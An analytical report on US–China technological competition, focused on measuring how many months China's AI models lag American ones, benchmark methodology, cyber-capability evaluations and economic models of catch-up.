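# Can the West keep its technological lead over China?

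## What is the Western technological lead, and in which fields does it exist?

The Western technological lead is how far the United States and its allies are ahead of China in advanced technology, above all in artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips that run it. Governments on both sides spend heavily to widen or close the gap. The US put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, under export restrictions in 2019, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. China has put more than 686 billion yuan (about €87.5 billion) into its chip industry since 2014 through a state fund, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*, a survey by a Berlin institute that studies China. The US has led in AI for years, but China has been gaining. The Associated Press, in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026), quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins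 University calling the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

"The West" is used loosely here to include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as North America and Europe. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published by Rhodium Group, use a similar grouping: the G7 countries and the whole European Union, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. They use market shares to score each layer of technology that AI depends on from 0 to 4. In semiconductors, the US alone scores 0.7 and China 0.6, while the other members of the group score 2.5. This understates the American position, because the score covers factories, tools and materials but not chip design, where US firms are strongest. Still, US allies hold much of what people call the American lead in chips, and they do not share a single policy towards China.

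### Inventing, producing, using

A country can lead in a technology by inventing it first, producing it at scale, or using it widely (economists call the spread of use diffusion). The country that leads in one of these often doesn't lead in the others. Sony of Japan brought the lithium-ion battery to market in 1991. In 2025 China made over 80% of the world's battery cells, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, and electric cars passed half of all car sales in China for the first time.

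China is far ahead in using industrial robots, but its lead in making them is smaller. Japanese and European firms long dominated the market. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 new robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of them, and the US came second with about 38,500. Chinese makers sold 55% of the robots installed in China, down from 57% the year before, as foreign suppliers' sales there grew faster than theirs.

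Experts disagree about how much a lead in invention is worth by itself. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, argued in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that for 98% of customers, a difference of one or two per cent between AI models does not justify paying 10 to 20 times more. By contrast, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese firm Tencent, has argued that a more capable model means higher productivity and profit for business customers, and that "good enough" suits consumer products much better than it suits companies.

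A lead in invention is naturally measured in lead time, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018 (the number labels a generation of chipmaking, and smaller is newer). SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart, produced a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei about five years later, so MERICS puts the lag at roughly five years. But lead time grows by a year for every year the follower stalls. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues still described China's advanced capacity as 7-nanometre, which would make the lead time about eight years. The lead in AI models is shorter, with Chinese models trailing American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023.

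Lead time doesn't measure quantity. A firm can match an old product and still make very little of it, so leads in production need a ratio or a share instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of that of the American chip designer Nvidia.

### Field by field

| Field | Who leads | Evidence |
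|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI models (the most capable at a given date) | US, in invention | US developers have made every model that advanced the frontier since 2023, Goujon and colleagues report. |
| Cloud computing | US, in production and use | US firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2025, by Goujon and colleagues' figures. |
| Chip design | West, in invention and production | Firms such as Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek account for most chips in computers and phones, Goujon and colleagues find. |
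| Chipmaking machines | West, in invention and production | Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, MERICS notes. |
| Jet engines | West, in invention and production | China's C919 airliner flies on engines from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. |
| Telecoms equipment | Roughly level | Chinese suppliers match Western ones in worldwide sales of mobile network radio equipment, Goujon and colleagues report. |
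| Industrial robots | China in use, narrowly ahead at home in production | China installed 59% of the world's new robots in 2025, by the International Federation of Robotics count. |
| Drones | China, in production | DJI of Shenzhen dominates consumer and commercial drones, Goujon and colleagues find. |
| Batteries | China, in production and use | China made over 80% of battery cells in 2025, the IEA estimates. |
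| Electric cars | China, in production and use | China built about 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars made in 2025, by IEA figures. |
| Solar panels | China, in production | Chinese factories make most of the world's panels. |

Whether the West leads China in AI models depends on the measure. Goujon and colleagues find that American models perform better, but rate the two sides at parity because their score also reflects adoption. Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese models made up 41% of model downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, against 31% for American models. These downloads are free, however, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers.

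Neither side clearly leads in telecoms equipment. The Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE have taken about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018. Western and allied firms laid nearly 90% of new undersea cable between 2020 and 2024. Each side also keeps the other out of much of its home market, so worldwide totals partly reflect the sizes of the two protected markets.

Western leads in machines also depend on Chinese materials, much as Chinese phone and robot makers depend on foreign chip technology. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and it dominates production of the rare-earth magnets used in electric motors, robots and chipmaking tools.

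### How developers make an AI model, and who supplies the inputs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. The strengths of those connections are numbers, called weights or parameters, which hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. Teams first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, they run this data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

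The result is a model with broad knowledge but unpolished responses. Post-training refines them by reinforcing answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a program confirms are correct. Developers then connect the model to a chat window, web search and other software. The model needs chips every time someone uses it, and more of them when it reasons at length before answering. Many recent gains have come from this longer reasoning. Building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars as of early 2026.

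The inputs, then, are data, algorithms, compute (the processing power that trains and runs the model) and engineers.

Neither side controls the data used to train AI models, since most of it is on the open internet and developers add synthetic data generated by algorithms or simulations. American firms have an edge in user data. The ChatGPT app had almost 995 million monthly users in June 2026, compared with 324 million for the next largest, Doubao from China's ByteDance. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese firms of distilling their models on a large scale, and Beijing rejects the accusation.

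AI algorithms spread easily between countries. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and Chinese developers also publish improvements. Moonshot AI, the Beijing firm behind the Kimi models, reported a technique that makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra compute.

The West's position is strongest in compute, which no single country supplies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to supply data fast enough to keep them working. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea hold about 85% of that market, and the American company Micron holds the rest. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned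 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent much of it to other companies. Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud provider CoreWeave are the main suppliers to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are the main suppliers to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

The US has received 72% of the AI compute that chipmakers have delivered since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. Chinese developers use Huawei chips, Nvidia chips that American rules have allowed them to buy, capacity rented abroad and, in some cases, smuggled hardware. Electricity is the one part of compute that China has in abundance. Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 it will have enough to spare for 280 gigawatts of AI data centres, more than double the American figure. Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so those data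 centres would do the work of roughly 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That would still be enough to match the US, if China could make the chips.

Both countries have strong engineers, but chips affect where they go and what they learn. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap in talent follows from its gap in compute. Researchers with few chips run few experiments and learn less from them, and the best people move to wherever the chips are. (A founder talking to investors has reasons to blame the hardware, though other Chinese developers say much the same.)

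### Two theses

One thesis holds that China will overtake the West, and in many fields already has. Its proponents point to China's very large population and home market, the world's densest network of factories, and a state that steers credit and subsidies to chosen industries for decades at a time. They argue that such a country does not need to invent first, because it can absorb what others invent, make it more cheaply, improve it through volume of production, and use the profits and experience to take over the research as well. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes China as the leader in creating emerging technologies too. Its main indicator is scientific publications, where China is well ahead, and it credits industrial policy, subsidies and close links between suppliers, manufacturers and researchers.

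The opposing view is that the West can stay ahead where it matters most. The hardest technologies depend on know-how spread over thousands of specialised firms in a dozen allied countries, which no state can buy or copy all at once. The West also has deeper capital markets, attracts researchers from everywhere, and lets many competing firms and universities try different things. Proponents point out that in AI the spending gap has widened, from about five to one in data centres in 2022 and 2023 to ten to one in 2025. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, compares 25 countries and places the US ahead of China in all five sectors it measures: AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. It attributes the US lead to large public and private investment, a strong and diverse research workforce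 and decentralised innovation, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. still ahead of China in tech race*. The index gives considerable weight to funding, which favours high-spending countries such as the US.

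## How far behind are China's AI models, and how is the distance measured?

Recent estimates put China's best AI models three to eight months behind America's. The estimates differ mainly because researchers tested models from different months on different tasks and used different rules to convert scores into time.

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program or a grader can mark. Epoch AI merges many of them into one score, its Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests new models, publishes an Intelligence Index for comparing current releases and a Progress Index for comparing models over several years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to work out lags in days. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs tests of its own. CAISI (2026) reported on the Chinese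 model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and in July it published an *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing firm Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills, and its results are in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
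| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
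| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and American models | 93 days |

Some rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the US. The two comparisons usually give similar results, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The results differed more in earlier years, when Meta's Llama models were both American and open-weight. This is partly why Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by only three months on average, while its average for Chinese models was seven.

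### Turning a score into months

Raschka's method is the simplest. He counts the days since a closed model on public sale first reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 64 days when it released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release cuts it, so a launch-day figure makes China look closer than an average over all days, which Epoch AI calculates.

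Gaps measured in points also fluctuate. 佘 (She Zongming, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?"), reported that the release of K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. K3.1 Pro scored 55 at the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Six weeks of American releases had returned the gap to 11 or 12 points by 4 December, a figure reported in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

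Matching dates is also difficult because two models almost never get the same score. The Substack writer scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one makes the lag too short, while counting from the one just below makes it too long. Fitting a smooth line through each country's models avoids this choice but hides any sudden break in the trend.

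Instead of matching dates, the lag can be estimated by dividing the score gap by the speed of progress. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was eight points behind on average. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Epoch AI's date-matching for the same models and months gave a lag of four months.

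Most of that difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has matched a closed one. Because benchmark scores have sampling error, Epoch AI randomly resampled its data many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favours the open model, and when Epoch AI instead required its score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The remaining month is well within the margin of error, since the eight-point gap could be anywhere from seven to 11 points, or six to nine months of progress. Epoch AI also likens eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six or seven months is therefore a better central estimate for early 2026 than four, which is the lag behind the newest closed model that the open one might plausibly have equalled.

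### Why 2.7% means very little

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%, which sounds small. The figure compares the Elo scores of the best American model (1,503) and the best Chinese one (1,464). Elo is the rating system used in chess. Here, the scores are based on people picking the better of two models' answers to the same question.

The system turns a difference in rating, d, into an expected share of wins:

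share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 39, the American model should win about 56% of comparisons, or five for every four it loses.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, so it depends on the level of the rating scale. That level is a matter of convention, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings. Giving the lead as a percentage is therefore like calling 20°C twice as warm as 10°C. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would reduce the lead to 1.6% and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but the share of wins would still be 56%.

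CAISI also reports its results on an Elo-style scale, but it matches models against tasks instead of against each other. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets an ability level and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

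The two gaps involve different models and measure different things. People comparing two good answers to an ordinary question may have little reason to prefer either, but the weaker model will fail outright when a program checks whether its software works. A model can therefore be almost level in popularity and still be far behind on hard tasks. Either gap has to be matched to a date before it can be expressed as a lead time.

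### Kimi K3

The argument over methods became public on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and was the largest open-weight model anyone had announced. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks".

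Moonshot's own results encouraged that reading. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. K3 also came first in a contest for building attractive web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

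But Moonshot's list included no test of cybersecurity or of working with very long documents, and little serious mathematics. Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months using Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months using Epoch AI's.

The two indices weight their tests differently. According to scaling01, agent tasks (in which a model uses tools over many steps) and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, while Epoch AI's method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and takes it into account. Scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index for measuring general ability and uses Artificial Analysis's as a guide to everyday usefulness. That seems right, though a business choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about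 usefulness.

Scaling01 estimated K3's score on Epoch AI's index from partial data. The later official score, 157.33, fell between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which supports Scaling01's estimate that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The gap is less certain than that estimate implies, because Epoch AI gives K3's score a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, K3 would have been about seven months behind at launch, and at the top, less than three months.

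K3 was clearly behind the strongest American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. The other test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. Even so, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, had on average fallen far short of completing it.

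### Public tests and held-out tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

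Developers are suspected of tuning their models to public benchmarks. They can train on similar problems, and sometimes the questions themselves leak into the training data. Held-out tests, which the testers keep private, are harder to prepare for. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

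*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern more widely. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, however. Many of the public tests are now too easy to separate the best models, regardless of which models have trained on them. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on a hard public test, the Chrome test, where it scored 21% to GPT-5.5's 41%. On PortBench it scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78%. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on both, so the difficulty of the tests explains at least part of what looks like tuning.

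A comparison of two software tests gives better evidence of tuning. GLM-5.2 was about four points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 18 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai had described the model's coding as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6.

The measured gap also seems to depend on the length of the task. On 70 short hacking problems set by UK AISI, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also says its set-up probably slightly understates what open models can do, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

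CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, whereas Artificial Analysis's index shows it holding steady. That is a fair reason to check CAISI's work, but its estimate of an eight-month lag agrees with the independent figure for private tests, and its next evaluation, of GLM-5.2, found a shorter lag.

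### Models the public can't use

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much earlier. Anthropic's staff had a version of it on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch AI's index at 161, a level that no model on general sale reached until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If the February version was the one Anthropic later tested, the best American model was about two months ahead of the best one on general sale.

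That doesn't mean two months should be added to every estimate, because Chinese developers have unreleased models too. The right adjustment depends on the difference between the delays on each side, which outsiders don't know. Scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in American laboratories might add a month.

The effect is probably largest in cybersecurity, where developers have the most reason to hold a model back. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome test, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. Moonshot has now also held back capability. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it measured and deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, so a hacking test of the model will understate what Moonshot can build.

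### Is the gap closing?

This table shows how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones, based on Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Each Chinese model was the country's best when it came out. The shorter lag runs from the release of the first American model with a higher score, and the longer one from the release of the last American record-holder with a lower score.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Months behind at release |
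|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | About 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

China's lag has fallen sharply only once, in 2024, when Chinese developers caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months and then kept gaining. That early lag still pulls up Epoch AI's seven-month average. Since then the lag has risen and fallen with no clear trend. It was probably smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had roughly doubled by the end of that year. The study of 17 benchmarks also found that the lag was smallest that January.

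Other measures have also moved in different directions. UK AISI's estimate of the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag grew slightly, from three months to four. Raschka's launch-day figures fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, but three launches are too few to establish a trend, and the lag was back at 93 days a month later. Factors other than the laboratories' own research may explain some of the movement, since Chinese firms had a quiet late summer after American defences against distillation tightened.

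Forecasts made by extending a line have done badly. Dborin, in *Prediction*, measured the open-weight lag on Artificial Analysis's index and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. That is the day on which Raschka measured 93 days. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, and never on Epoch AI's. Scaling01 also expected Moonshot to reach the level of Mythos Preview around 23 December. K3.1 Pro seems to have got there two months early, since in October it was already above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about equal to Mythos Preview. (This is on the Progress Index, so the comparison is loose.)

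Neither side has broken away, and that looks stable. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, wrote in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that American companies have a commanding lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier score on Epoch AI's index rose six points a year, so a model seven months behind trailed by about 3.5 points. The score has since risen 14 points a year, which makes the same lag about eight points.

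## Why do followers catch up, and when do they overtake?

China's lag in AI models has risen and fallen since late 2024 without closing or growing for long. Economists' standard explanation for gaps that settle like this is that a country behind the frontier can borrow what others have already invented, and the further behind it is, the more there is to borrow. As it catches up, there is less left to borrow, so its progress slows until it matches the leader's pace, still some distance behind. To overtake the leader, it has to do something other than borrow.

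### The advantages of backwardness

The idea goes back to Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that a backward country may develop differently "by the very virtue of its backwardness", and often faster. Marx had written that industrial countries show backward ones a picture of their future, which Gerschenkron called a half-truth.

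Gerschenkron argued that latecomers found substitutes for things they lacked and Britain had when it industrialised, such as capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs. Large banks supplied the capital in Germany. In Russia, which was further behind, the state did so, and more coercively. According to Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, the theory also implies that more backward countries build larger plants and rely more on borrowed technology. Fishlow's main criticisms are that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to who controls the state, and that he built his theory mostly on successes. Because of this second problem, the theory can't be used to estimate how likely a country is to catch up.

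Abramovitz, an economist at Stanford, explained why followers catch up in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). A leader that replaces a 20-year-old machine with the best one available gains 20 years of progress. If a follower's 20-year-old machine was already ten years out of date when it was new, the same replacement gains 30 years. That extra gain shrinks as the follower modernises, so catching up tends to slow down.

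But backwardness usually has causes, and the same causes can stop a country from modernising. Abramovitz used the term "social capability" for what a country needs to exploit foreign technology, including education, experience of running large firms, and banks and markets that can finance them. The countries with the most potential to catch up are "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that nobody knew exactly what social capability meant or how to measure it.

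His evidence was output per hour worked in 16 industrial countries between 1870 and 1979. The lower a country's productivity in 1870, the faster it grew over the next 109 years, with hardly an exception (the rank correlation was −0.97). The spread among the 15 countries other than the US shrank by more than two-thirds. But Abramovitz pointed out that the sample was biased towards countries that caught up, because all 16 had industrialised successfully. And although the 15 followers converged on one another, on average they made no net gain on the US over the whole period. Catch-up was strong only in the quarter-century after the Second World War.

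### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, put the idea into equations. They wanted to explain why education helps an economy grow, and they noted that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier. In their model, the wider the gap between the best known techniques and those in use, the faster people adopt new ones, because they have more to gain. They had first considered a model in which the techniques in use trail the best known ones by a fixed number of years, but found it unrealistic. The same rule about the gap works for a leading country and a follower.

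Let T be the level of technology at the frontier and A the follower's level. The frontier grows at rate g, and the follower closes a fraction c of the gap each year:

dT/dt = gT

dA/dt = c(T − A)

What matters is the ratio r = A/T. Borrowing raises it and the frontier's growth lowers it:

dr/dt = c(1 − r) − gr

The ratio stops changing when the two effects cancel out, which happens at

r = c / (c + g)

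The lead time, L, follows from this ratio. Going back L years divides the frontier's level by e^(gL), which must bring it down to the follower's, so e^(−gL) = c/(c + g), and therefore

L = ln(1 + g/c) / g

Faster progress leaves the follower further behind in ability but closer in time. In an ordinary industry, the frontier might improve by 5% a year (g = 0.05) while the follower closes a fifth of the gap each year (c = 0.2). The follower then settles at 80% of the frontier, about 4.5 years behind. A very fast field might have g = 1 and c = 2. Because these are continuous rates, the frontier multiplies by about 2.7 each year, and the follower would halve its distance from a stationary frontier about every four months. It settles at 67% of the frontier but only 4.9 months behind.

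Followers also make discoveries of their own. If that raises the follower's level at rate s, then

dA/dt = c(T − A) + sA

and the ratio becomes

r = c / (c + g − s)

The lead time is now ln(1 + (g − s)/c) / g. The follower draws level only when its own research advances as fast as the frontier (s = g), however quickly it borrows.

| Frontier growth (g) | Borrowing rate (c) | Own progress (s) | Follower's level | Lead time |
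|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 4.9 months |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 2.7 months |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 4.9 months |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 80% | 2.7 months |

Suppose the leader makes borrowing harder and halves c from 2 to 1, while s stays at 0.5. The lead grows from about 2.7 to 4.9 months and then stops growing. About half of the change in the follower's level comes within six months. If the barrier also prompts the follower to do more of its own research, raising s to 0.75, the lead returns to about 2.7 months.

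The table also has two followers that are both 4.9 months behind. One borrows quickly but does no research of its own, and the other borrows half as fast but does a lot of its own research. If all borrowing stopped, the first would fall another year behind every year, and the second another six months. We can't tell from the lag alone which kind of follower China is.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured c, g or s for AI, and the values for the fast field produce a lag similar to recent estimates for Chinese models. "67% of the frontier" doesn't correspond to any benchmark score. Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple". The model here takes the frontier's growth as given, although a leader might work harder with a rival close behind, or invest less if the rival takes its customers. It also has only one kind of technology, leaves out chips, and assumes the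 leader never learns from the follower. Abramovitz noted that followers often lead in particular branches before they catch up overall, and the old leader can then borrow from them.

The main result also holds in a more detailed model, in which firms choose how much to spend on adopting foreign techniques (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson 2026, *Technology and Economic Development*). In this model, a country behind the frontier grows at the frontier's rate in the long run. If it grew more slowly, it would eventually fall so far behind that borrowing techniques became very easy, and its growth would recover. Education, secure property rights and the cost of adoption determine how far behind it settles.

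### What determines the speed of borrowing

The rate c combines many factors. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, studied it in firms. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, just as students who have learned one programming language learn the next more easily. Research therefore produces new knowledge and also makes other people's knowledge easier to use.

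c and s are therefore linked. A follower that does more of its own research will borrow faster, and one that only copies will gradually get worse at copying. A firm cannot gain absorptive capacity just by hiring, because much of what its engineers need is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Newcomers take time to acquire it.

Cohen and Levinthal also described what they called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. The firm may fail to see which new developments matter, and each one it misses makes the next harder to learn. This contradicts the simple model, in which falling further behind always makes a follower catch up faster.

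Suppose instead that the borrowing rate is proportional to the follower's level relative to the leader's, so that c = kr. The ratio then settles at 1 − g/k if k is larger than g, and otherwise falls towards zero. With g = 1, k = 3 and no research by the follower, it settles at 67%, which puts the follower 4.9 months behind, as in the simple model with c = 2. Halving k puts the follower 13 months behind, whereas halving c in the simple model puts it only eight months behind. Halving both again leaves the follower 13 months behind in the simple model, but makes it fall further and further behind in this one.

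A barrier to borrowing technology could delay a follower by a few months or keep it behind for good, depending on whether followers learn more slowly as they fall further behind. Chinese AI developers closed most of a 14-month gap during 2024, so a lag of that length did not stop them from gaining ground.

### When followers overtake

Catch-up alone can't explain changes of leader, such as the US passing Britain in productivity in the late 19th century. Between 1870 and 1979, Britain fell ten places in Abramovitz's group of 16 countries.

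Part of his explanation is that a technology can suit some countries better than others. The new methods of that period saved labour but needed large markets, a lot of capital and plenty of raw materials, and the US had all three. Europeans could know exactly how an American factory worked and still be unable to run one profitably. The US now has a similar advantage in AI, because current methods work better with huge amounts of compute and American companies own most of it. That advantage would shrink if new methods needed much less compute, or if electricity became scarcer than chips.

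Abramovitz also thought that social capability can grow as a country catches up, which may carry it past the leader. Meanwhile, the leader can struggle to change, because its factories, railways and power systems fit together, so replacing one part may mean rebuilding others, and because interest groups defend existing arrangements. But he expected America's and Europe's education and scientific base to decay slowly, if at all.

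Followers also have to switch from imitation to invention, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that powerful incumbent firms can block that switch. In the simple model, a blocked switch would keep s below g permanently.

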